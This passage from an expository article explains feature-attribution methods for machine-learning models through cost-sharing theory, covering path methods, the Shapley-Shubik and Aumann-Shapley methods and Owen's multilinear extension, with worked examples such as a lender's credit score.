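Without the dummy axiom, part of the cost of A's unit may fall on B, and the proof is harder. Moulin and Vohra give each agent a separate flow and prove that these flows exist using Hall's marriage theorem, a result about when a set of supplies can meet a set of demands. The agents' flows again add up to one unit from start to finish, but each arrow's flow is now divided among the agents. Under the dummy axiom, all of an arrow's flow belongs to the agent whose demand it raises.

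The method determines the flow uniquely, but not always the list of paths. Suppose each town asks for two units. There are six paths, which form three mirror pairs:

- A, A, B, B with B, B, A, A
- A, B, A, B with B, A, B, A
- A, B, B, A with B, A, A, B

The second and third pairs give the same shares for every cost function, because in both of them half the flow takes each route to (1, 1) and half takes each route onwards. Symmetry leaves a single free number in this case, the fraction of the flow that passes through (1, 1).

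When every agent asks for exactly one unit, the problem reduces to the set functions of Shapley's theorem. Each path is then an order in which the agents arrive, and symmetry leaves only the Shapley value. When each agent asks for two units, more than one method satisfies the axioms, so uniqueness fails even for discrete inputs.

### Continuous demands

*Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) directly proves the corresponding theorem for demands that can take any non-negative value. The theorem assumes a cost-sharing problem, so f is non-decreasing and f(0) = 0. It also requires f to have continuous slopes and every cost share to be non-negative.

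Lundstrom and colleagues state that, under these assumptions, a method satisfies efficiency, additivity and dummy if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods. The distribution over paths can vary with x, but for a given x it must be the same for every f. Friedman states explicitly in the working paper *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing* that the average may be over infinitely many paths.

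Part of the grid argument carries over almost unchanged, with the slope ∂ᵢf replacing the costs of a town's own arrows. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that, under linearity and dummy, the attribution of feature i depends on f only through this slope. If f and g have the same slope in feature i everywhere, then feature i is a dummy in f − g and its attribution there is zero. By linearity, its attributions for f and g are therefore equal.

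Since a model's output can fall as a feature rises, the theorem doesn't cover machine-learning models as it stands.

For costs, the paths can be understood through rationing, the problem of dividing a limited supply among people who have asked for more than there is. *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* (Moulin, 2002) connects rationing with additive cost sharing. Suppose the plant can deliver only part of what the towns want. A rationing rule sets how much each town gets, and as the supply grows from zero to the full amount, the towns' rations trace out a path.

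If the rule gives every town the same fraction of its demand, the path is the straight line used in Aumann-Shapley. If it puts the towns in a random order and serves each one fully before the next, averaging over the orders gives Shapley-Shubik. If it gives each town the same amount as the others until that town's demand is met, economists call the method serial cost sharing.

Serial cost sharing and the Aumann-Shapley method both satisfy all four axioms, but they can divide a cost differently when demands differ. With f = x₁²x₂ and demands (2, 1), the towns have to divide a cost of 4. The serial path first raises both demands from 0 to 1, which adds 2/3 to the first town's share. It then raises x₁ alone from 1 to 2, which adds 3, for a total of 11/3. Under Aumann-Shapley, which follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the first town pays 8/3.

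The serial result also depends on the unit of measurement. If we measure the second town's water in half-units, its demand becomes 2, equal to the first town's, and the serial path becomes the straight line. The first town's share drops from 11/3 to 8/3 although nothing about the plant has changed. This dependence on units may be tolerable when all the demands are for water, but it makes little sense for the lender, whose inputs are in dollars and years. If the path raised income by one dollar for every extra year in the job, the whole change in job history would be complete by the time income had risen by nine dollars. The four axioms do not exclude such a path, because none of them concerns units.

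### How far the axioms narrow down x₁²x₂

The axioms left the share s of x₁ undetermined for f = x₁²x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). This f satisfies Friedman's assumptions because it is smooth, non-decreasing in each variable on the box, and zero at the baseline. The methods to consider are therefore averages of attributions along monotone paths.

One convenient family of paths is (t, tᵖ), where p is any positive number. At p = 1 this is the straight line. When p is large, x₂ stays close to 0 until x₁ has nearly finished, and when p is close to 0, x₂ rises almost at once. The slope of f in x₁ is 2x₁x₂, which equals 2tᵖ⁺¹ on the path, so x₁ gets

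∫₀¹ 2tᵖ⁺¹ dt = 2/(p + 2).

As p goes from 0 to infinity, this share falls from 1 to 0. Efficiency, dummy and linearity therefore allow any split of this function in which each share is between 0 and 1.

Symmetry makes a large difference. On the mirror path (tᵖ, t), x₁ gets 2p/(2p + 1), and the average of a path and its mirror image gives

s = 1/(p + 2) + p/(2p + 1).

| p | x₁ on the path | x₁ on the mirror path | Average |
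|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 0.286 | 0.909 | 0.597 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.952 | 0.560 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.995 | 0.507 |

The single paths differ widely, but their symmetric averages stay between 1/2 and 2/3. We can prove these bounds for every symmetric average, including those outside this family.

Symmetry and linearity made x₁'s share of x₁²x₂ equal to x₂'s share of x₁x₂². On a given path, the first share is ∫ 2x₁x₂ dx₁. The second is ∫ 2x₁x₂ dx₂, because the slope of x₁x₂² in x₂ is also 2x₁x₂. Averaged over the paths, both integrals equal s, so s is half the average of their sum:

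s = ½ × average over paths of ∫ 2x₁x₂ d(x₁ + x₂).

Let u = x₁ + x₂. On a monotone path, u rises from 0 to 2 and never falls. The largest and smallest possible s depend only on how large and how small x₁x₂ can be at each value of u.

For the upper limit, a product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so x₁x₂ is at most u²/4. This gives

s ≤ ½ ∫₀² 2(u²/4) du = 2/3.

For the lower limit, x₁x₂ is never negative. Both features are also at most 1, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is never negative either, which rearranges to x₁x₂ ≥ u − 1. The first bound is the stronger one while u is below 1, and the second takes over after that. Hence

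s ≥ ½ ∫₁² 2(u − 1) du = 1/2.

A path gives 2/3 only if it keeps x₁ and x₂ equal all the way, which only the straight line does. A path gives 1/2 only if one of the features is at 0 until u reaches 1, and one is at 1 from then on. The only two paths that do this move one feature completely before the other. The Aumann-Shapley method therefore gives the highest value in the range, 2/3, and Shapley-Shubik gives the lowest, 1/2. Weighted averages of the two methods give every value in between.

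We can find s for the remaining methods with Green's theorem, which turns an integral around a closed curve into one over the region inside it. For a path taken together with its mirror image, s is 2/3 minus the integral of |x₁ − x₂| over the region between the path and the diagonal. The further the path is from the diagonal, the closer the split is to equal shares. For p = 2, the integral is 1/60, which gives the 0.65 in the table.

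The same calculation gives the range of s on a grid, where each feature moves from 0 to 1 in n equal steps. The path closest to the diagonal is a staircase, which cuts off n small triangles. Their integrals add up to 1/(6n²), so s can range from 1/2 to 2/3 − 1/(6n²). With one step, both limits are 1/2. The upper limit rises to 5/8 with two steps and 0.665 with ten. The half-step method that gave 7/12 lies inside the two-step range, because four of its six equally weighted orders pass through the midpoint.

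The range is wider for higher powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the same argument with Green's theorem gives a range from 1/2 to 100/101. The one-at-a-time paths again give the lowest value, and the straight line gives the highest. All these limits depend on the condition that shares are never negative, which excludes paths that turn back. Without that condition, a path could circle an area beside the diagonal any number of times, and s could be any number.

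## How does the Shapley-Shubik method extend the Shapley value?

The Shapley-Shubik method treats each feature as either at its baseline value or at its input value, even if it can take values in between. For a fixed baseline, it uses the set function v, where v(S) is the change in the model's output when only the features in S move to their input values. Each feature's attribution is its Shapley value in v. This method gave the lender's features 200, 50 and 50. In cost sharing, economists call v(S) the stand-alone cost of S.

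The method is also an equally weighted average of n! path methods, one for each order of the features. Each path follows the edges of the box. The first feature in the order moves all the way from baseline to input, then the second, and so on. Only one feature moves along each edge, so that feature gets the whole change in f along that edge.

For x₁²x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), each of the two paths gives all the credit to the feature that moves last, so each feature gets 1/2 on average. This equal split depends on the zero baseline. If the features instead move from (1, 1) to (3, 2), the function rises from 1 to 18, and x₁ gets much more than half of the increase.

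| Path | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| through (3, 1) | 9 − 1 = 8 | 18 − 9 = 9 |
| through (1, 2) | 18 − 2 = 16 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| average | 12 | 5 |

For x₁x₂ between the same two points, the shares are 3 and 2. So the shares do depend on the powers when the powers affect the corner values.

### From committees and accounts to models

The method's name is a little misleading about its origin. Sun and Sundararajan cite a 1954 paper by Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik for the method, but that paper is about voting power in committees. A committee member either joins a group or doesn't, so the paper doesn't deal with amounts.

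The application to costs came from Shubik alone. In *Incentives, Decentralized Control, the Assignment of Joint Costs and Internal Pricing*, Shubik (1962) asked how a firm can reward managers according to what their decisions are worth to it when the figures depend on how accountants assign shared costs. In *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* (1984), he recalled suggesting in 1962 that Shapley's axioms could be reinterpreted as accounting conventions. The efficiency axiom is the easiest to recognise as an accounting convention, since accountants want the books to balance and every cost to be allocated. Shubik admitted that an economist might wonder why anyone assigns overheads at all.

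Sun and Sundararajan applied the method to attribution in 2011, allowing nonzero starting values and functions that can decrease as well as increase. Sundararajan and Najmi named it baseline Shapley in 2020.

The "features" can also be blocks of data. Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021), in *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*, compare a model's predictions on two samples, such as last year's loan applicants and this year's. They replace blocks of one sample with the matching blocks of the other and apply Shapley's formula to the resulting change in predictions. Each block can be a feature, a set of applicants, or a combination of the two.

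### Same corners, same attributions

For a change from (0, 0) to (1, 1), Shapley-Shubik uses only a function's values at the corners of the box between those points. It therefore gives x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂ the same attributions, even though x₁²x₂ is smaller everywhere inside the box.

In the lender's case, suppose two banks use identical models, except that a "high" income means more than 35,000 at the first and more than 59,000 at the second. For the same two applicants, all eight values of v are the same, and income gets 200 points at both banks. But at the first bank, the applicant who earns 60,000 could lose 20,000 of income without changing the score, while at the second, a loss of 2,000 would bring it back to 400. The attributions don't show how secure the score is.

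This isn't always a defect, because some features, such as whether an applicant owns a home, have no intermediate values to ignore. The method also gives the same attributions whether one measures income in dollars or on a logarithmic scale.

Sundararajan and Najmi miscalculate the baseline Shapley attributions for the smaller of x₁ and x₂. With baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), they report 2.5 and −1.5. By their own definition, each feature gets 1/2, because the function is 0 at (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 1), and 1 at (5, 1). Averaging over monotone paths could not give a negative attribution in this example, since the function never decreases when either feature increases.

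The corners can also be strange inputs. Suppose a lender compares a 50-year-old who has spent 25 years in one job with a 20-year-old who has spent one. Some corners describe a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. For images with an all-black baseline, Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the method mixes black pixels with pixels from the picture. The training data may contain nothing similar to such inputs, so the model's outputs for them may be fairly arbitrary, but the attributions still depend on those outputs.

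### Random-order methods

A random-order method also averages over the edge paths, but it can give them unequal weights. The weights are non-negative, add up to one, and don't depend on the model. Changing them can change the attributions a great deal. For example, the lender's income feature gets 0 points under any weighting in which it always moves first, and all 300 if it always moves last.

Economists sometimes have reasons to treat players unequally. Shubik mentions Shapley's 1981 proposal to weight players when dividing expenses, and his own work with Robert Weber on weights in sharing the costs of a defence system. One way to use such weights is to make some players more likely to arrive late.

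Random-order methods satisfy efficiency, dummy and linearity, as all averages of paths do. If a random-order method also satisfies symmetry, it must be Shapley-Shubik. The product of the features in a group T, with every feature running from 0 to 1, stays at 0 until the last member of T moves, so that member gets all the credit. A feature's share is therefore the total weight of the orders in which it comes last among the members of T. Symmetry requires these totals to be equal for all members of T. This holds for every group T, and the corner values of any f are a weighted sum of the corner values of such products, so the attributions for every f are fixed.

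With two or three features, this forces the weights to be equal. With four, the weights can differ, though the attributions must still equal the Shapley value. For example, we get the Shapley value if we weight equally the 12 of the 24 orders that an even number of swaps can produce from a given order, and give the other 12 no weight.

When input values differ, symmetry constrains the attributions less. One method moves the features from the baseline to their input values one at a time, smallest input value first, and averages over ties. It satisfies all four axioms. For x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 5), it gives x₂ the whole 15. If we then measure x₂ in units ten times as large, its value becomes 0.5, and x₁ gets the whole 15. Affine scale invariance rules out this method by requiring the same attributions in every unit. Friedman and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs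 or Surplus*, show which axioms single out the random-order methods among all methods that satisfy additivity and dummy.

Sun and Sundararajan prove that, for multilinear functions, every path method gives the same attributions as some random-order method, although the weights on the orders may depend on the baseline and the input. For example, the curved path (t, t²) gives x₁ ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3 of x₁x₂. A random-order method gives the same result if it puts weight 1/3 on the order in which x₂ moves first. The match fails for x₁²x₂, which is not multilinear, because the curved path gives x₁ half of the credit and the same weights give it only a third.

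### What it takes to compute the attributions

An exact calculation can require the model's output at all 2ⁿ corners. If each output takes a thousandth of a second, this takes about 17 minutes with 20 features and more than 12 days with 30. Shubik expected that in practice one could quickly rule out many combinations in a cost problem, but this is rarely possible with a neural network. Sun and Sundararajan cite hardness results, including one for weighted voting, which suggest that no fast exact method works for all functions.

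Attributions are much easier to compute for some functions. When f is a product of features, Sun and Sundararajan's algorithm finds a feature's attribution in a number of steps proportional to n². Shapley's weights depend only on the size of a group, so the algorithm can add up the terms for all groups of the same size before applying the weights.

In the example of the firm, spending is amount times price times exchange rate, the price rises from 1 to 12, and the exchange rate rises from 1 to 1.5. To find the attribution of the amount, we multiply the price by the exchange rate for each combination of the two having moved or not, then add the products that have the same number of moved variables. The sum is 1 when neither has moved, 12 + 1.5 = 13.5 when exactly one has, and 18 when both have. The amount rises by 1, so its attribution is 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 13.5 + 1/3 × 18, or about 8.6. With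 more variables, the algorithm builds these sums one variable at a time, without listing the groups. For a sum of products, we repeat the calculation for each term and add the results.

For other models, we usually draw orders at random, move the features in each order, and average the changes. Each order passes through n + 1 corners, and all orders share the first and last, so 1,000 orders of 30 features need about 29,000 outputs instead of a billion. The sampled attributions still add up to exactly f(x) − f(x'), because the changes do so in every order. A dummy feature still gets exactly zero. Symmetry holds only approximately, because two interchangeable features may get slightly different attributions by chance.

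The sampling error depends on how much a feature's contribution varies between orders. The lender's income feature adds 300 points in two thirds of the orders and nothing in the rest, which gives a standard deviation of about 141. With 100 sampled orders, the typical error is 141/√100, or about 14 points. Reducing it to 1.4 points takes 10,000 orders. Pairing each sampled order with its reverse helps in this case, because income adds 300 in at least one order of every pair. With 50 pairs, the typical error is 10 points.

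Shapley-Shubik does not require the slope of f, which is a considerable advantage for decision trees. A tree's output is constant except for jumps where a feature crosses a threshold. The lender's model is of this kind. Its slope is zero wherever it is defined, so adding up slopes along a path gives every feature zero and misses all 300 points. Shapley-Shubik counts the jumps because it compares outputs at the corners.

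Linearity also makes it practical to compute exact attributions for forests of small trees. If every path through a tree has at most three questions, the tree contains at most seven questions in all, so it uses at most seven features and has at most 128 corners to check. For a forest of 100 such trees, we can compute each tree's attributions exactly and average them. This takes at most 12,800 evaluations of single trees, even if the forest uses hundreds of features.

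### Averaging over baselines

When no single baseline is compelling, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using random baselines. By linearity, each feature's attribution is then the average of its attributions for the individual baselines, and the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

We can draw a new baseline with each random order, so this needn't multiply the computing time by the number of baselines, and the average still approaches the right value. A single baseline at the average of each feature gives the same result for a linear model, but generally not for other models, because their output for an average applicant generally differs from their average output.

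Random baselines give the same result as SHAP's conditional expectation when the features are independent. The input's values on the features in S then carry no information about the remaining features, so averaging over the cases that share those values is the same as fixing the features in S and drawing the rest from the full distribution.

Shuffling, which draws each feature separately from the data, makes the features independent, but it can also change the total to be divided among them. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, f is x₁x₂, the input is (1, 1), and the data are half (0, 0) and half (1, 1). Drawing whole cases as baselines gives an average output of 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide, and each feature gets 1/4. If we draw the two features separately, (0, 1) and (1, 0) also occur. The average output then falls to 0.25, which leaves 0.75 to divide, and each feature gets 3/8.

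The conditional expectation also gives 1/4 each in this example, although the features are perfectly correlated. The methods can therefore agree even when the features are not independent, although independence guarantees agreement.

Shanbhag and colleagues describe the established methods KernelSHAP and Quantitative Input Influence as averages of baseline Shapley over different distributions of baselines. Anyone comparing results from such methods should first check which distribution each one used.

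Random baselines preserve dummy and linearity, but they preserve symmetry only if the baseline distribution treats the two features alike. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, and both features take the values 1 and 2 independently, but x₁ is 2 in 90% of cases and x₂ in only half. For the input (2, 2), x₁ gets 2 − 1.9 = 0.1 and x₂ gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. It is also a sensible account of what sets this input apart from the others, because a value of 2 is more common for x₁ than for x₂.

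## How does the Aumann-Shapley method extend the Shapley value?

Shapley-Shubik treats each feature as one player. The Aumann-Shapley method instead splits each feature into a very large number of players, each responsible for a tiny part of the feature's move from baseline to input, and adds up their Shapley values to get the feature's attribution. With so many players, almost every order of arrival gives a path close to the straight line from baseline to input, which is why the method uses that line.

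### Games in which no single player matters

Aumann and Shapley's 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games* deals with games that have infinitely many players, none of whom has any significance alone. In a 1968 RAND Corporation memorandum, *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, they noted that such games had recently attracted attention as models of mass phenomena in economics. Neyman's *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (2001) gives the examples of a corporation's many minor stockholders and the consumers in a competitive market, who affect the outcome together but hardly affect it individually.

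In these games, the players are the points of an interval, and v assigns a number to every measurable group of players. A single player's share would be zero, so a division rule assigns shares to groups instead. The shares of two groups with no members in common must add up to the share of the combined group.

In the water plant example, we can treat every drop of demand as a player. For a group S of drops, let μ₁(S) and μ₂(S) be the fractions of the first and second towns' demand that S contains. If f(a, b) is the cost of supplying a fraction a of the first town's demand and b of the second's, then v(S) = f(μ₁(S), μ₂(S)). Mathematicians call μ₁ and μ₂ non-atomic measures because no single drop has positive weight. For features, each player is a tiny part of a feature's change.

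### Why only the diagonal counts

The Shapley value averages over random orders of arrival. Orders of infinitely many players are awkward to define, so we first suppose that each town has 10,000 equal players. Each player gets an arrival time drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, which makes all orders equally likely.

A player who arrives at time t finds each of the others already there with probability t. At t = 0.5, the group already there has about 5,000 players from each town, with a standard deviation of 50, so it almost always contains half of each town to within about one percentage point. More generally, Neyman shows that when the players' weights add up to 1, the total weight present at time t has mean t and a variance of at most t(1 − t) times the largest single weight. This variance goes to zero as the largest weight goes to zero.

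*Values and Derivatives* (Mertens, 1980) calls such a group a "perfect sample" of the population. Each tiny player's share is the amount the player adds to a perfect sample, averaged over all sample sizes.

A perfect sample of size t contains the same fraction t of every feature, so it lies on the diagonal of the box, at the point x' + t(x − x'). Adding a small extra fraction dt of feature i changes that feature by (xᵢ − xᵢ') dt and f by ∂ᵢf times that amount. Summing over all the players who make up feature i gives

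Aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ') ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(x' + t(x − x')) dt.

This is the path method of the straight line. Game theorists call it the diagonal formula.

This formula gives two functions the same attributions when they agree in a thin tube around the diagonal, even if they differ at every corner except the baseline and the input. Shapley-Shubik instead depends only on the functions' values at the corners.

### The uniqueness theorem

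No value exists on the class of all games with a continuum of players, so a uniqueness theorem has to apply to a smaller class. Aumann and Shapley's best-known class, pNA, is built from powers of non-atomic measures μ that give the whole population weight 1, such as μ(S) or μ(S)³. It contains all weighted sums of these powers and all limits of such sums. If f has continuous partial derivatives and is zero at the origin, the game f(μ₁(S), …, μₙ(S)) belongs to pNA.

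A value on this class is a rule that satisfies linearity, efficiency, symmetry and positivity. Linearity and efficiency are defined as before. Symmetry, in Shapley's original form, means that relabelling the players only relabels their shares. Positivity means that if v never falls when players join a group, no group's share is negative.

Neyman states Aumann and Shapley's theorem that pNA has exactly one value. For smooth functions of finitely many measures, the diagonal formula gives that value.

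The dummy axiom isn't on the list because it follows from symmetry when there are infinitely many players. Suppose a block of players never affects v, and divide it into three parts. All three parts get equal shares, because we can swap any two of them without changing v. Because the block is a continuum, we can also relabel its players so that the first part becomes the first two parts together. One part's share must then equal the combined share of two parts, so each part's share is zero.

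As in Neyman's 1989 theorem on finite games, the axioms can determine a unique value even when they are applied to only part of the class. According to Neyman's survey, Hart and Monderer proved in 1997 that there is only one value on a family of smooth non-atomic games if the family is closed under weighted sums and contains all the non-atomic measures and every subgame of its members.

### Cutting each feature into pieces

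We can also reach the Aumann-Shapley method without infinitely many players, by splitting each feature into m equal pieces instead of the two used in the half-step method. Each piece is again a player, and a feature gets the sum of its pieces' Shapley values. Sun and Sundararajan point out that random orders concentrate around the diagonal as m grows, so the result approaches Aumann-Shapley if f is regular enough.

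For x₁²x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), we can calculate the result exactly for every m. When a pieces of x₁ and b pieces of x₂ have arrived, x₁ = a/m and x₂ = b/m, so the function equals a²b/m³. Here a²b is the number of ways to pick a first and a second piece of x₁, possibly the same one, and a piece of x₂ from those that have arrived. The function is therefore a sum of m³ unanimity games, one for each way to make these three picks from all the pieces, each with weight 1/m³.

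If the two picks from x₁ are different pieces, the unanimity game needs three pieces to be present. They share its value equally, and x₁ owns two of them, so x₁ gets 2/3. If both picks are the same piece, the game needs only two pieces, and x₁ gets 1/2. The second pick repeats the first in a fraction 1/m of all choices, so the share of x₁ is

s = (1 − 1/m) × 2/3 + (1/m) × 1/2 = 2/3 − 1/(6m).

| Pieces per feature, m | Share of x₁ |
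|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.583 |
| 5 | 0.633 |
| 10 | 0.650 |
| 100 | 0.665 |
| limit | 0.667 |

With one piece per feature, this is Shapley-Shubik. With two, it is the half-step method that gave 7/12.

The share of x₁ converges faster than the paths do. With 100 pieces per feature, x₁ and x₂ typically differ by about 0.07 halfway through a random order, but the share of x₁ is 1/600 below its limit. This shortfall equals the integral of |x₁ − x₂| over the region between the path and the diagonal, so it depends on the square of the gap between x₁ and x₂.

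The pieces don't have to be equal in size. Neyman states that if f has continuous slopes, we can make the difference between every piece's Shapley value and the value from the diagonal formula as small as we like, relative to the piece's size, by making the largest piece small enough. For x₁²x₂, we don't need to cut x₂, because it appears only once in the product.

### Kinks and jumps

The limit can depend on how we cut the features if f has a kink on the diagonal. One example is f = min(x₁, x₂, x₃), with every feature running from 0 to 1. Adding a piece raises f only if its feature is lower than the other two. If we cut all three features into the same number of pieces, each feature gets 1/3 by symmetry.

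If we now cut x₃ much more finely than the others, x₃ is almost exactly t at time t, while x₁ and x₂ are each equally likely to be a little above or below it. So x₃ is the smallest only when both of the others are above it, which happens a quarter of the time. Its share tends to 1/4, and the others get 3/8 each. Neyman cites Aumann and Shapley's proof that games of this kind have no single limit.

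Mertens later extended the diagonal formula to such games by averaging the slopes at random points near the diagonal. The points are drawn from a distribution that stays the same however the players are relabelled. In this example, his method gives each feature 1/3.

Jumps can be easier to handle, as when a group of voters wins once its combined weight reaches a fixed quota. Neyman states that if all the voters are small enough, every group's power is close to its share of the weight. In Serrano's parliament of 100 seats, a one-seat party had a tenth of the power, but that result depended on the presence of the two large parties.

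The small-piece limit also distinguishes the two banks that Shapley-Shubik treated alike. The first bank counts income above 35,000 as high, which is a sixth of the way from 30,000 to 60,000. The second counts only income above 59,000 as high. Suppose both count savings above 11,000 as good, which is halfway between the two applicants' savings, and job history as good after eight years, which is more than three quarters of the way.

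With many small pieces, the three features advance almost together. At the first bank, income is already high when savings pass the halfway mark, so savings complete the requirements and get all 300 points. At the second bank, income is the last to pass its threshold, so it gets all 300 points.

The diagonal formula does not work here because it uses slopes, but the limit of small pieces needs only differences in f. That limit can fail if two thresholds lie at the same fraction of the way from the baseline to the input, because tiny differences in the order in which the pieces arrive then determine which feature crosses its threshold last.

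### Why symmetry between pieces restores uniqueness

The four axioms on f do not determine how to split x₁²x₂ between x₁ and x₂, because the two features are not interchangeable in it. The Aumann-Shapley theorem requires symmetry between pieces of features, which applies far more often than symmetry between whole features.

The function (2x₁ + x₂)³ rises from 0 to 27 as both features go from 0 to 1. The two features are not interchangeable here either, but half of the change in x₁ raises the sum 2x₁ + x₂ by 1, and so does the whole change in x₂. We can therefore divide the change in the sum into three interchangeable parts, two from x₁ and one from x₂. Each part gets 9, so x₁ gets 18 and x₂ gets 9.

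The same reasoning works for any function of a positively weighted sum of the features. Any two groups of pieces that add the same amount to the sum can be swapped without changing the game, so they must get equal shares. As Neyman explains, the only division unchanged by all these swaps gives each group a share proportional to what it adds to the sum. Efficiency then determines what the shares must add up to.

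We can now build x₁²x₂ from such functions:

6x₁²x₂ = (2x₁ + x₂)³ − 2(x₁ + x₂)³ − 6x₁³ + x₂³.

| Term | Value at (1, 1) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2x₁ + x₂)³ | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| −2(x₁ + x₂)³ | −16 | −8 | −8 |
| −6x₁³ | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| x₂³ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| sum | 6 | 4 | 2 |

By linearity, x₁ gets 4/6 of x₁²x₂, or 2/3. No other value is possible once symmetry applies to pieces.

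This proof uses powers of weighted sums as Shapley's uses unanimity games. Every polynomial that is zero at the baseline is a sum of such powers, so linearity, efficiency and symmetry determine its attributions. Positivity extends the result to the rest of pNA because it guarantees that a small change in the game, measured by how much v can rise and fall as a group grows, changes the shares only slightly. Two values that agree on all these polynomials must therefore agree on the games that the polynomials approach.

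The stronger symmetry rules out Shapley-Shubik, which gives x₁ only 17 of the 27 points for (2x₁ + x₂)³. It also rules out splitting each feature into any finite number of pieces. With m pieces per feature, one piece of x₁ adds as much to the sum 2x₁ + x₂ as two pieces of x₂, but it is added all at once, while the two pieces of x₂ can be added at different times. The pieces of x₁ therefore don't get exactly double shares, and x₁ receives 18 − 1/m points, which reaches the required 18 only in the limit as m grows.

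This reasoning assumes that equal-sized pieces of a feature are alike, which is easier to accept for litres of water than for years of age.

### Credit in proportion to the exponent

For a product of powers, the diagonal formula reduces to a simple rule. Let f = x₁^k₁ × … × xₙ^kₙ with a baseline of zero, and let K be the sum of the exponents. At the point tx on the diagonal, the function equals t^K f(x). Differentiating a power brings down its exponent, so xᵢ ∂ᵢf(tx) = kᵢ t^(K−1) f(x). Integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives

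Aᵢ = (kᵢ/K) f(x).

Each feature thus gets credit in proportion to its exponent, which for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ means 100/101 and 1/101.

The calculation with pieces explains the rule. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, we pick a piece of x₁ 100 times and a piece of x₂ once. If the pieces are small enough, these are almost always 101 different pieces, 100 of them from x₁. Repeated picks are much more common here than for x₁²x₂, so convergence takes more pieces.

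To see how many, we leave x₂ whole and cut x₁ into m pieces. The number k of pieces that arrive before x₂ is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to m, and x₂ then gets (k/m)¹⁰⁰. The share of x₂ is the average of this amount over k.

| Pieces of x₁ | Share of x₂ in x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.0156 |
| 1,000 | 0.0104 |
| limit | 0.0099 |

The rule also applies to sums of products by linearity. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two methods on (x₁ + x₂)³ with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1). The function expands to x₁³ + 3x₁²x₂ + 3x₁x₂² + x₂³, and the four terms equal 125, 75, 15 and 1 at the input. Aumann-Shapley gives x₁ all of the first term, two thirds of the second and one third of the third, or 125 + 50 + 5 = 180. x₂ gets the remaining 36. The attributions are therefore in the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs, a property called proportionality. Shapley-Shubik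 splits the two middle terms equally and gives 170 and 46.

With any other baseline, the exponents must refer to distances from the baseline, and this is how Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state the rule. Suppose x₁²x₂ moves from (1, 1) to (3, 2), and write y₁ = x₁ − 1 and y₂ = x₂ − 1. The increase in the function is then

2y₁ + y₁² + y₂ + 2y₁y₂ + y₁²y₂.

At the input, y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 1, so the terms are 4, 4, 1, 4 and 4, which add up to 17. Both methods divide the first four terms the same way, giving 10 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. They differ only on the last term, which Shapley-Shubik splits equally and Aumann-Shapley splits two to one in favor of x₁. The totals are 12 and 5 under Shapley-Shubik, and about 12.67 and 4.33 under Aumann-Shapley. A nonzero baseline can therefore make the two methods' results much closer than you would expect from the exponents in the original formula.

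### Owen's multilinear extension

The ordinary Shapley value is itself an application of the Aumann-Shapley method. In 1972, the game theorist Guillermo Owen showed how to turn a set function v into a function of continuous variables. Suppose each player i joins a group with probability qᵢ, independently of the others. Owen's multilinear extension of v is the expected value of the group that forms:

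F(q₁, …, qₙ) = Σ v(S) × (product of qᵢ over i in S) × (product of 1 − qᵢ over i not in S),

where the sum runs over all groups S. F is multilinear, and it equals v at the corners, where every probability is 0 or 1.

Now apply the Aumann-Shapley method to F, from the baseline where every qᵢ is 0 to the input where every qᵢ is 1. The slope of F in qᵢ is the expected amount that player i adds to a random group of the others. On the diagonal, each of the others is present with probability t, so the group is exactly S with probability t^|S| (1 − t)^(n − |S| − 1). Integrating this over t gives

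∫₀¹ t^|S| (1 − t)^(n − |S| − 1) dt = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!,

which is the weight in Shapley's formula. The attribution of qᵢ is therefore the Shapley value of player i. The variable t again acts as an arrival time, but the formula is now exact for any number of players.

In the lender's case, the score rises by 300 if income is high and at least one of savings and job history is good. With q₁ for income, q₂ for savings and q₃ for job history, the extension is

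F = 300 q₁(q₂ + q₃ − q₂q₃).

On the diagonal, the slope in q₁ is 300(2t − t²), and its integral is 300(1 − 1/3) = 200. The slope in q₂ is 300(t − t²), and its integral is 300(1/2 − 1/3) = 50. Job history also gets 50 by symmetry. Averaging over the six orders gave the same attributions.

Sun and Sundararajan describe their theorem on when the two methods agree as a converse to Owen's result. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, both methods integrate partial derivatives along the straight line from all zeros to all ones. Aumann-Shapley uses the derivatives of f itself, whereas Shapley-Shubik first replaces f with the multilinear function that has the same corner values. For x₁²x₂, that function is x₁x₂, which is why Shapley-Shubik gives the two features equal attributions.

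## Which further axioms select one method, and can one method satisfy them all?

Many methods for continuous inputs satisfy efficiency, dummy, linearity and symmetry, so further axioms are needed to select one. Friedman and Moulin studied four further axioms for cost-sharing problems, keeping additivity and dummy throughout. Three pairs of these four axioms each select a single method or a small family of methods. No additive method that satisfies dummy can satisfy any of the other three pairs, so such a method can satisfy at most two of the four axioms.

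### The four candidates

Two of the axioms apply only to goods that economists call homogeneous. Such goods affect the cost only through their total quantity, like water of the same quality piped to different towns.

- Scale invariance: changing the unit of a demand does not change the cost shares.
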